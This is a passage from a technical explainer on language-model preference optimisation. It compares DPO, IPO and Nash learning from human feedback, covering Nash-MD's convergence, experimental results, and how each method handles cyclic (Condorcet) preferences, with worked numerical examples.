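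The study trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and tracked a sample of 1,000 training pairs. When the Pythia model's validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss fell mostly because DPO widened the margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

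*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) attributes the difficulty to saturation: a reference that ranks a pair wrongly moves the logistic function towards its flat region, which shrinks the gradient. This isn't true at the first step, when h = 0 and every pair has a weight of one half. The gradient shrinks as the margin grows, and it may be almost gone while the pair is still in the wrong order. For c = 50 and β = 0.1, the weight has dropped below 0.01 by the time the two responses are equally likely. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this "premature satisfaction" and proposes Hybrid-DPO to correct it. Hybrid-DPO is also abbreviated to HyPO, but it is a different method from Song and colleagues' HyPO.

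DPO can in principle correct any pair that the reference policy ranks in the wrong order, if training continues long enough. IPO and the normalised hinge can't do so when the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than the margin at which they stop, unless training on other pairs increases the margin further.

Weakening the reference's influence doesn't clearly help, though. The ranking study multiplied the reference term in DPO by factors from 0 to 2, and found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together only when the reference had a strong influence. The study recommends starting from a better reference policy, or training in rounds on fresh responses. If each round also uses the latest policy as its reference, every margin starts again from zero. At τ = 0.1, IPO can then move a pair's margin by 10 over two rounds, compared with only 5 in one, but the limit on the distance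 from the original model also doubles.

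## What does Nash learning from human feedback optimise?

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) trains a preference model on human comparisons, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. IPO trains a policy to beat responses from the data distribution μ, which stays fixed as the policy improves. Once the policy wins almost every comparison, its win rate gives little information about which of its responses are best. Nash learning replaces μ with an opponent that improves along with the policy.

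### A preference model in place of a reward model

A reward model scores one response at a time, whereas a preference model takes two responses to a prompt and outputs p(y ≻ y'), the probability that a rater prefers y. Munos and colleagues started from a language model prompted to choose between two summaries and trained it to minimise the average of −log p(y_w ≻ y_l) over the recorded pairs. Because a preference model compares the two responses directly, it can represent preferences that no set of scores can reproduce.

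"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" also argues that a preference model depends less than a reward model on which pairs the developer collected. In the earlier example, 73% of raters prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 75% prefer A to C. With enough votes on each pair, a flexible preference model learns these three numbers whatever the mix of pairs. A reward model has only two independent score gaps to fit all three. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, it fits the gaps between A and C (1.10) and between B and C (0.99), and so predicts that only 53% of raters prefer A to B. If nearly all the comparisons involve B, it predicts 73% for A over B but 88% for A over C.

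Munos and colleagues prove the general result that the best Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the distribution that supplied the pairs. The scores change with that distribution unless they can also reproduce every individual preference. If preferences follow Bradley–Terry, this difference between the two kinds of model disappears.

The difference between a reward model and a preference model would matter most to a developer who alternates between training the policy and collecting new comparisons. Each round changes the distribution of responses, so Munos and colleagues expect that the developer would have to relearn a reward model from scratch but could just update a preference model with the new data.

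The argument assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. Munos and colleagues accept that with finite data a preference model, like a reward model, is more accurate where it has seen more comparisons. If training moves the policy towards text unlike anything in the data, both kinds of model have to extrapolate. On held-out summaries, their preference model agreed with raters about 78% of the time and a reward model of the same size about 76%. Both models were trained and tested on comparisons of Reddit summaries, so this small advantage doesn't measure how accurate they are when the distribution changes.

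A theoretical result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, supports the argument at the level of policies. They assume unlimited comparisons from users who each follow their own Bradley–Terry scores. Under these assumptions, Nash learning's worst-case guarantee on the users' average satisfaction doesn't depend on how the developer samples the pairs, while the guarantees for RLHF and DPO do.

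### A game between two policies

Let p(π ≻ π') be the chance that a rater prefers a response from π to a response from π'. Nash learning looks for the policy that maximises its worst-case win rate:

max over π of min over π' of p(π ≻ π').

This describes a game in which one player picks π, the other picks π', and each player's payoff is the chance that its response wins. The game is constant-sum because the payoffs always add up to 1, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. It is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same policies and the same raters judge them.

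In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing policy alone. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option a third of the time. A player who favours rock loses to an opponent who favours paper, but nobody can gain an advantage over an even mixture. In the preference game, an opponent can always copy π and win half the time, so no policy can guarantee more than 50%. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some policy does guarantee 50%. If one response beats every other, the policy can always give that response, but otherwise it may have to mix several.

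The idea predates its use for language models. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 2015 work by Dudík and colleagues, who called the solution a von Neumann winner. Gölz and colleagues identify this solution with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that picks the winner at random from a carefully chosen distribution.

The game requires p(y ≻ y') and p(y' ≻ y) to add up to 1. Human preferences satisfy this if raters ignore the order of the responses, but a network that reads one response before the other may not. When Tiapkin and colleagues evaluated their models with a 27-billion-parameter language model as judge, it gave contradictory judgments in about 40% of comparisons after they swapped the order. Averaging a preference model's outputs over both orders makes the probabilities add up to 1, but doubles the computation.

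Nash learning and RLHF can select different policies even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and the policy must produce the first response twice as often as the second. A policy that gives the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time has an average score of 0.73. A policy that always gives the third response has an average score of only 0.69, but it beats the mixed policy 50.5% of the time. RLHF therefore selects the mixed policy, and Nash learning selects the one that always gives the third response. They differ because a response with a high enough score can raise the average by any amount, but its probability of winning a comparison can't exceed 1.

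### The game with a KL penalty

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player, partly because the preference model is more reliable near the reference policy. The first player's payoff becomes

p(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref),

and the other player's payoff is 1 minus this. (They write μ for the reference policy, where μ here always means the data distribution.)

If the opponent's policy π' is fixed, its KL term is a constant, and what remains is the IPO objective with π' in place of μ. The best reply is therefore

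π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(p(y ≻ π')/τ).

At the equilibrium, both players use the same policy and each is the best reply to the other, so

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ).

This is a fixed-point condition, because π appears on both sides. IPO's optimum has p(y ≻ μ) in the exponent, which a developer could in principle compute before training, but Nash learning's exponent depends on π itself, so an algorithm has to find the policy step by step. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call the solution a quantal response equilibrium, the game-theoretic term for players who choose better options more often but not always.

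Only one policy satisfies the condition. Suppose that π₁ and π₂ both do. Dividing one condition by the other and taking logarithms gives

log[π₁(y)/π₂(y)] = [p(y ≻ π₁) − p(y ≻ π₂)]/τ + a constant.

Now average both sides over responses from π₁ and subtract the average over responses from π₂. The left side becomes KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁). The right side becomes

[p(π₁ ≻ π₁) − p(π₁ ≻ π₂) − p(π₂ ≻ π₁) + p(π₂ ≻ π₂)]/τ.

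The first and last terms are each one half, and the middle two add up to 1, so the total is zero. Both KL divergences must then be zero, which means that π₁ and π₂ are the same policy. The argument holds for any positive τ. Without the penalty, there can be many equilibria. For example, if all responses are equally good, every policy is an equilibrium.

The penalty weakens the 50% guarantee slightly. A policy can beat the regularised equilibrium more than half the time, but only if it is further from the reference policy than the equilibrium is. At τ = 0.1, its win rate can exceed 50% by at most 10 percentage points for each additional unit of KL divergence.

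As with IPO, the margin between any two responses is their difference in win rates divided by τ, so it can't exceed 1/τ. When there are only two possible responses, IPO and Nash learning have the same optimum, because if a share p of raters prefers y₁, the win rates of y₁ and y₂ differ by p − ½ against any opponent that mixes the two.

IPO and Nash learning can give different margins for the same two responses when μ contains others. In the earlier example, with two good responses scored 2 and 1 and a μ of mostly poor ones, IPO at τ = 0.1 gave the good responses a margin of 0.11. If the reference policy produces only those two responses, Nash learning compares them with each other and gives a margin of 2.3. That margin is smaller if the reference policy also produces mostly poor responses, because the KL penalty keeps some of them in the equilibrium policy.

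### Nash-MD step by step

Repeatedly replacing the current policy with the best reply to it doesn't always lead to the equilibrium. In a game like rock-paper-scissors with a small τ, the policy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, avoids this cycle by computing the best reply to the average of all past policies. That average converges to the equilibrium, but a developer would have to store every past model and sample from all of them.

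Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, needs only the current policy π_t and the reference policy. (MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that limit each step by a chosen measure of distance, here the KL divergence.) Each update has two parts:

1. Form the opponent m_t, a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy: m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−α_t)·π_ref(y)^(α_t). This amounts to averaging their log-probabilities, with weight α_t on the reference policy.
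2. Move from the opponent towards the responses that beat it: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y)·exp(α_t·p(y ≻ m_t)/τ).

The new policy maximises (α_t/τ)·p(π ≻ m_t) − KL(π ‖ m_t), so it improves on the opponent without moving far from it. Online mirror descent, an older method, has the same KL term but plays against π_t instead of m_t. Its standard guarantee covers only the average of past policies, because the individual policies can circle the equilibrium.

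For Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues prove that

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − α_t)·KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2α_t²/τ²,

where π* is the regularised equilibrium. Mixing in the reference policy shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by a fraction α_t at each update, and the last term allows for the error of taking a finite step. If training starts at t = 0 and α_t = 2/(t + 2), the error term falls fast enough that after T updates

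KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

This is called last-iterate convergence because the guarantee applies to the final policy, which is the model the developer will use. If the guarantee applied only to the average of the policies, the developer could have to store 10,000 models after 10,000 updates. The bound also does not depend on the smallest probability in the reference policy, which is tiny for a language model. Munos and colleagues point out that a similar guarantee for playing against π_t does depend on it.

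The theorem covers policies with a separate parameter for each response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the theorem also treats the preference model as known, so it doesn't account for that model's mistakes.

### Two updates on three responses

The three-response example used earlier for IPO also illustrates how the algorithm behaves. Raters always prefer y_a to the other two and always prefer y_b to y_c, the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, and τ = 0.1.

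In the first update, α₀ = 1, so the opponent is the reference policy, and the update gives exactly IPO's optimum for μ = π_ref.

In the next update, α₁ = 2/3. The opponent's log-probabilities are weighted one third to the new policy and two thirds to the reference policy, which lowers the probability of y_a from 96.4% to 69.6%. Against this stronger opponent, the three responses win 65.2%, 19.0% and 3.8% of the time. y_a is about 3 times as likely as y_b under the opponent. The update multiplies that ratio by exp(6.67 × 0.462), or about 22, so y_a ends up about 66 times as likely as y_b.

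| Policy | y_a | y_b | y_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| After one update (IPO's optimum) | 96.4% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| Opponent in the next update | 69.6% | 22.9% | 7.5% |
| After two updates | 98.3% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Equilibrium | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

IPO makes y_a 28 times as likely as y_b, and y_b 28 times as likely as y_c. The equilibrium makes y_a about 144 times as likely as y_b but gives y_b and y_c nearly equal probabilities. Its opponent almost always gives y_a, which beats both of them, so y_b's advantage over y_c has little effect. Nash learning thus mainly separates responses by how well they do against a strong opponent, while IPO with a uniform μ also separates y_b from y_c, even though both lose to y_a.

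The KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy falls from 1.02 at the start to 0.022 after one update and 0.006 after two. The theorem guarantees that the policy eventually converges to the equilibrium, but its bound after two updates is 267, far too loose to predict how many updates a developer will need.

### The version for language models

A language model can't update the probability of every possible response separately. Nash-MD-PG, the policy-gradient version, samples a response y from the current policy and an opponent's response y' from the mixture, asks the preference model to compare them, and moves the parameters in the direction

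∇ log π(y)·[p(y ≻ y') − ½ − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

If y is likely to beat y', the bracket is usually positive and the step makes y more likely. If y is likely to lose, the step makes it less likely. The last term pushes down the probability of any response that has already become much more likely than it is under the reference policy. Subtracting one half reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its average. If raters can respond during training, a developer can use their votes directly instead of a preference model.

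Nash-MD-PG updates only the sampled response y. The opponent's response y' affects the size and sign of the step but isn't itself updated, so the method isn't contrastive. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* argues that contrastive methods could be more data-efficient because they update both responses, and introduces a contrastive method that aims for the same equilibrium.

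The practical algorithm also departs from the theory in how it mixes the two models. Sampling from the geometric mixture of whole responses would require normalising over every possible text, so Munos and colleagues mix the models' next-token log-probabilities and normalise at each token. The product of these token distributions differs from the mixture in the theorem, and they did not analyse the difference.

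They also keep the mixing weight α (which the paper calls β) constant during a run, whereas in the theorem it falls towards zero. With a constant α, training can settle only at a policy that is the best reply to its own mixture with the reference policy. This policy is IPO's optimum for μ = π_ref at α = 1, and the regularised equilibrium at α = 0. For other values of α, the target is somewhere between the two. However, α = 0 is plain self-play, which may circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

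Sampling from two models at once can take a lot of compute. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their language-model experiments because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours with the available code. Hugging Face's TRL library includes a *Nash-MD Trainer*, which takes prompts without recorded responses and either a pairwise judge or a reward model. Developers who choose a reward model can no longer represent inconsistent preferences.

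### Results on Reddit summaries

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD-PG on the TL;DR summarisation task. They started every policy from the same fine-tuned model, which also served as the reference policy. The preference model and the RLHF baseline's reward model each had 3 billion parameters. They trained every policy for 10,000 steps, then used PaLM 2 Large to judge 2,000 comparisons for each pair of policies, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

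| Mixing weight α | Win rate against the fine-tuned model | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 (reference policy only) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Values of α from 0.125 to 0.375 did best, and the policy with α = 0.125 beat every other policy in the study. It beat RLHF 60% of the time, which is well outside the margin of error, but the results at neighbouring values rise and fall irregularly, which suggests that chance differences between training runs also affected the results. RLHF beat the fine-tuned model 99% of the time, more often than any of the Nash policies did. The Nash-EMA variant, whose opponent uses the averaged parameters of past policies, did worse than Nash-MD with α up to 0.5.

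Munos and colleagues say they didn't intend the experiment to show that one method is superior. They trained RLHF with a reward model and the Nash policies with a preference model, so the quality of these models affects the result as much as the objective does. They also used the same settings for all the Nash runs instead of tuning each one.

The comparison between mixing weights is cleaner, because those runs shared a preference model and a regularisation strength of τ = 0.008. The policy at α = 1 was trained only to beat the fine-tuned model, yet it beat that model less often than any other policy in the table. Munos and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to its one opponent and exploited the preference model's errors. But it also scored lowest against the fine-tuned model when the score was computed with the training preference model and included the KL terms, at 93.3% compared with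 98.6% for α = 0.125. Its training was meant to maximise that score, so overfitting would have raised it.

A weak training signal seems a better explanation. Once a policy beats the fine-tuned model almost every time, p(y ≻ y') − ½ is close to ½ for nearly every response it samples. The gradient then contains little information about which responses are better and is mostly noise. A stronger opponent keeps the outcomes uncertain, so comparisons still distinguish good responses from better ones.

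## What does each method aim for when preferences are inconsistent?

DPO, IPO and Nash learning differ most when no set of scores can reproduce the raters' preferences. Such preferences can arise even when each rater is consistent. Suppose a third of the raters rank three responses y₂, y₁, y₃ from best to worst, a third rank them y₁, y₃, y₂, and a third rank them y₃, y₂, y₁. Then two thirds prefer y₂ to y₁, two thirds prefer y₁ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₃ to y₂. This is Condorcet's paradox, and the loop of majority preferences is a Condorcet cycle.

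Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, a reward model can rank every pair as the majority does if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Any cycle of more than three responses includes three that form a cycle themselves, so checking triples is enough. The condition concerns only the order of the scores, so preferences can meet it without fitting Bradley–Terry.

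Policies can beat one another in a cycle even when every rater agrees on one ranking of the responses. In an example from Munos and colleagues, responses are the numbers 1 to 9 and larger is better. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each 5 times in 9. A developer who compares models only by their win rates against each other could find no best model, although always answering 9 would beat all three.

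### The error that a larger model cannot remove

For any three responses A, B and C, Bradley–Terry requires the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A to sum to zero. Wills and colleagues call this sum the curl. They use the triangle-curl, the average squared curl of three responses drawn independently from μ, to measure how badly Bradley–Terry fits.

In the cycle above, each of the three log-odds is log 2, or 0.69, so the curl is 2.08. In the earlier example with majorities of 73%, 73% and 75%, the order is consistent but the curl is 0.89. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) makes the same distinction by splitting preferences into a part that scores can express and a cyclic part, which may be too weak to change the order.

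Wills and colleagues show that DPO's excess loss is at most the sum of a term that shrinks as the network grows and the triangle-curl divided by 24. The triangle-curl depends only on the preferences and on μ. They also prove that if all true and predicted preference probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl. For the cycle above with a uniform μ, the triangle-curl is 0.96, so the unavoidable excess is between about 0.018 and 0.040. Its exact value is 0.038. The best scores are all equal, so the best DPO can do is predict an even split on every pair.

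Estimating triangle-curl from real votes is still an open problem. It will be difficult with one vote per pair, because a single vote gives infinite log-odds.

When Bradley–Terry doesn't fit the raters' preferences, the size of its error on each pair depends partly on how often that pair is compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training minimises the average KL divergence from the raters' probabilities to the fitted ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Errors on rarely compared pairs therefore add little to this average.

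A good fit to Bradley–Terry doesn't prove that raters are consistent, either. Pukdee and colleagues prove that preference pairs always fit Bradley–Terry when a developer takes every preferred response from a strong model and, independently, every rejected response from a weak one. The score is then the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. The fit comes from how the developer built the pairs, so it would be just as good if raters' real preferences were cyclic.

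*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) adds that a reward model may represent different responses too similarly to tell them apart. A cycle with clear majorities remains in the model's representation unless that representation is poor, so a better representation won't remove the cycle.

### Why DPO and IPO rank responses identically

DPO still has a definite optimum when Bradley–Terry fails. Let r_i be the score of response y_i and μ_j the probability of y_j under μ. On a comparison of y_i with y_j, the average logistic loss has a slope of σ(r_i − r_j) − p(y_i ≻ y_j) in r_i. If both responses are independent draws from μ, the slopes for y_i must average to zero over its opponents, so

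Σ_j μ_j σ(r_i − r_j) = p(y_i ≻ μ).

The right side is the win rate of y_i against μ. The left side is F(r_i), where F(r) = Σ_j μ_j σ(r − r_j) is the same increasing function for every response. A response with a higher win rate must therefore have a higher score. The two optimal policies are

- DPO: log[π(y_i)/π_ref(y_i)] = F⁻¹(p(y_i ≻ μ))/β + a constant
- IPO: log[π(y_i)/π_ref(y_i)] = p(y_i ≻ μ)/τ + a constant

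The higher a response's win rate against μ, the more DPO and IPO raise its probability relative to the reference policy. They differ only in degree, because DPO's F⁻¹ stretches the differences between win rates, while IPO uses them directly. This holds for any preferences, cyclic or not, provided DPO has a finite optimum. RLHF uses the same scores as DPO, so it produces the same order.

Voting theorists call this order the Borda count. In a Borda election, a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival the voter ranks lower. If μ is uniform, the win rate against μ is the Borda count rescaled. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves the ordering result for DPO by adapting earlier work on reward models, and points out that IPO maximises the same count directly.

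The Borda count can rank a response first even though a majority prefers another. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), five people choose a colour. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the others by three votes to two, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option head to head. But red has 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2. With a uniform μ, a uniform reference policy and β = τ = 0.1, the methods give these policies:

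| Method | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| IPO | 65% | 33% | 2% |
| Normalised hinge | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 31% | 64% | 5% |

DPO and IPO put red first, while the hinge loss ties red with blue. Nash learning puts blue first, and without the KL penalty it would always choose blue.

DPO and IPO also need the responses in each pair to be drawn independently if they are to share a ranking. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of just three comparisons: A beats B 99% of the time, C beats B 80% of the time, and D beats C 80% of the time. DPO adds log-odds along the chain, which puts A 4.6 above B and D only 2.8 above B, so it ranks A above D. IPO adds the margins between wins and losses, which puts A 98 percentage points above B and D 120 points above B, so it ranks D above A. The two methods can therefore produce different rankings when a dataset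 pairs responses selectively.

Even with independent draws, the ranking depends on μ. Shirali and colleagues construct two equally large groups of raters who disagree strongly about y₁ and y₂. Raising the share of a third response in μ from 2% to 4% changes whether DPO prefers y₁ or y₂, even with unlimited data. They also analyzed a Pew survey of 5,101 people about buying an electric vehicle, treating the four possible answers as responses. A modest change in how often each answer appeared as an opponent changed which one had the highest Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that contributors who understand the rule could exploit it by choosing which comparisons to provide.

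### The four-response example

Azar and colleagues reported a case in which DPO and IPO lead to different responses. In the table below, each entry is the chance that the row's response beats the column's response, and the last column is the row's average.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Win rate against uniform μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4975 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3775 |
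| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.6875 |

The first three responses form a cycle, and y₄ beats all of them. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO picks y₄ but DPO picks y₁, and they attribute DPO's choice to y₁'s 99% win rate over y₂.

DPO's optimum is also y₄ when pairs are drawn uniformly. Solving the equation for the scores gives about −0.02, −0.54, −0.27 and 0.83. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, DPO gives y₄ a probability of more than 99.9%. IPO gives the four responses probabilities of 12%, 4%, 6% and 78%. The 99% win rate of y₁ over y₂ has less influence than Azar and colleagues suggest, because scores have to match average win rates. Raising that win rate from 75% to 99% adds only six percentage points to the average for y₁.

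An uneven μ doesn't explain the reported difference. If the other three responses were equally common, y₁ would have the highest win rate only if y₂ made up more than 58% of μ, and IPO would then prefer y₁ too. A small sample of votes or a selective choice of pairs could have produced the result, but then the result wouldn't reflect a difference between the two objectives on this matrix.

### A cycle with uneven data

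Nash learning differs from the other methods on the cycle from the beginning of this section. IPO and Nash learning have the same optimum when there are two responses, but their optima can differ when there are three. Suppose that μ produces y₁ 60% of the time and y₂ and y₃ 20% of the time each, the reference policy is uniform, and β = τ = 0.1.

The win rates against μ are 50% for y₁, 56.7% for y₂ and 43.3% for y₃. DPO's scores are about 0, 0.27 and −0.27. The last column below gives the best opponent's win rate against each policy.

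| Method | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6% | 93% | 0.4% | 65% |
| IPO | 29% | 56% | 15% | 55% |
| Normalised hinge | less than 0.01% | more than 99.9% | about 0% | 67% |
| Nash learning | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% |

DPO and IPO favour y₂ because it beats y₁, the most common response in the data. The raters' preferences alone don't favour any response, since each beats one of the others and loses to the other by the same margin. If y₂ had been the most common, both methods would have favoured y₃. If μ were uniform, each response would have a 50% win rate, and both methods would leave the reference policy unchanged.

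Nash learning's solution is the uniform policy for any τ, because every response wins half the time against that policy, which satisfies the fixed-point condition. The solution doesn't depend on μ, provided that the preference model has learned all three probabilities correctly. The best opponent against each of the other three policies always gives y₃, the response that beats y₂.

### The case for mixing responses

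Munos and colleagues argue that a mixture of responses represents divided raters better than any single response. In their example, one type of rater always prefers y₂ to y₁, a second always prefers y₁ to y₃, and a third always prefers y₃ to y₂. Each type splits evenly on the other pairs. If the types are equally common, the overall preferences form the same two-thirds cycle, and the equilibrium without a KL penalty gives each response a probability of one third.

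Now suppose type 1 falls to 30.3% of raters and the other two rise to 34.8% each. The equilibrium barely moves, giving y₁ and y₂ 34.8% each and y₃ 30.3%. A reward model trained on uniform pairs scores y₁ slightly higher than the others, so RLHF without a KL penalty always chooses y₁. If type 1 became slightly more common instead, RLHF would always choose y₂.

This sudden switch happens only when the penalty is left out. At β = 0.1 with a uniform reference policy, RLHF gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of about 44%, 24% and 32%. It reacts more strongly than the equilibrium does, but it still mixes responses. The types are also peculiar, because no single scoring function fits even one of them. Type 1, for example, is indifferent between y₁ and y₃ and between y₃ and y₂, yet always prefers y₂ to y₁. Condorcet's three rankings illustrate the same point with raters who are each consistent.

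Liu and colleagues show that, without a KL penalty or ties, Nash learning gives a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other. Otherwise, the equilibrium mixes at least three responses. Preferences can contain a cycle without causing mixing. In the four-response matrix of Azar and colleagues, for example, y₄ beats every other response, so the equilibrium puts all its probability on y₄.

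Gölz and colleagues offer a different argument, based on how satisfied users are on average. They assume that each user assigns every response a value between 0 and 1, and prefers one response to another with log-odds equal to b times the difference in value. A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value of the method's policy, in the population of users where this ratio is largest. Nash learning has a distortion of about b/2 for large b, and no method can guarantee lower distortion if each user supplies only one comparison. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about b even without a limit on KL divergence. With a limit, their distortion can grow exponentially in b, or be unbounded if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently.

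These are worst cases. At b = 5, even Nash learning, which has the best guarantee, has a distortion of about 2.5, so it may achieve only 40% of the best possible average value. The guarantee is limited because votes show which response a user prefers but not how strongly.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with summaries. One third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value but the highest Borda count, at 50.2% against 49.9% for each of the others. They are also the Condorcet winner, beating each of the others by 50.3% to 49.7%, so Nash learning without a KL penalty would always choose them. Nash learning's better worst-case guarantee therefore doesn't make it the better method for every population.

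### The case against

Mixing responses doesn't necessarily make users happier on average. If each of Condorcet's three groups values its first choice at 2, its second at 1 and its last at 0, every response has an average value of 1, and so does every mixture. Over many prompts, the equilibrium spreads disappointing responses more evenly among users, but each user still gets their least preferred response a third of the time.

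When there is a Condorcet winner, Nash learning without a KL penalty always gives that response, even if a large minority of raters prefers another. For example, if 51% prefer one of two responses, it never gives the other. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that no smooth payoff function of the preference probability can make the policy's probabilities exactly match the raters' preferences. Many payoffs do preserve weaker properties, such as choosing the Condorcet winner, or choosing only from the smallest group of responses that all beat everything outside it. Developers who want each group of raters to have influence in proportion to its size need another objective, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to provide.

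Small errors in the preference model can also cause large changes in the equilibrium. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call this "fragile consensus". In an example from Liu and colleagues, response y₄ beats y₁, y₂ and y₃ with 53%, 52% and 51% of the votes, so the equilibrium always chooses y₄. Among the others, y₁ beats y₂ with 51%, y₂ beats y₃ with 51%, and y₃ beats y₁ with 54%. If the preference model puts y₄ at 49% against y₃ instead of 51%, the equilibrium becomes 50% y₃, 25% y₂ and 25% y₄.

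The KL penalty reduces this sensitivity. At τ = 0.1 with a uniform reference policy, the same error lowers the probability of y₄ only from about 29% to 27%. Ahmed and colleagues go further by training against the worst preference model within a chosen distance of the estimated one. On summarisation, language-model judges preferred their policies to Nash-MD's in five of six configurations.

### How often are real preferences cyclic?

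The theoretical estimates depend heavily on assumptions about raters. For three responses, Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings at random and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. They also prove that, with at least three raters who rank independently at random, the chance of avoiding a cycle falls exponentially as the number of responses grows. The result still holds if raters favour some responses, as long as there is a fixed limit on how strongly they do. But a cycle counts even if it occurs among responses that the model would almost never produce, so near-certain cycles don't imply that DPO loses much by ignoring them.

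Language-model judges vary widely in how often their preferences form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports cycles in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge choosing at random on every pair would produce a cycle in 25% of tests.

Noise alone can produce rates like these. If raters follow Bradley–Terry exactly, three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and each pair gets one vote from a different rater, the three votes will form a cycle about 13% of the time. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) found that removing cycles improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and concluded that most of the cycles were noise. That evidence is suggestive at best, because removing genuine cycles might also help a method that assumes a single ranking.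 *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes instead that a model's answers follow several consistent orderings, which produce cycles when pooled, as in Condorcet's paradox.

Researchers who need cyclic data usually construct it. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) took responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, which rates qualities such as honesty and helpfulness separately, and changed the criterion between comparisons so that the preferences formed a cycle. This gave four test sets of 216 to 363 examples. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) used the same approach but added a fourth response that beat the other three. It found that preference models learned to recognise the dominant response before they learned the cycle. These tests measure whether a model can represent a cycle, but they don't measure how often raters produce one.

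None of these figures comes from people comparing a language model's responses. Measuring genuine cycles among human raters would take many votes on all three pairs in each triple of responses, which most preference datasets don't have.

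## Can a contrastive loss reach the Nash equilibrium?

IPO learns from both responses in a pair, but its opponent μ stays fixed. Nash-MD-PG's opponent improves during training, but each step updates the policy on only one of the two responses it samples. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* combined the two methods by changing the source of IPO's pairs. In online IPO, the policy being trained writes both responses and a preference model labels them, while the loss stays the same. If training converges, it converges to the regularised Nash equilibrium. Getting it to converge is harder, and much of the later work addresses this problem.

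### Online IPO is self-play

When pairs come from μ, the IPO loss has a zero gradient only at the policy π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ). Online IPO puts the current policy in place of μ, so the gradient vanishes only if

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ).

This is the fixed-point condition for Nash learning with a KL penalty, and exactly one policy satisfies it.

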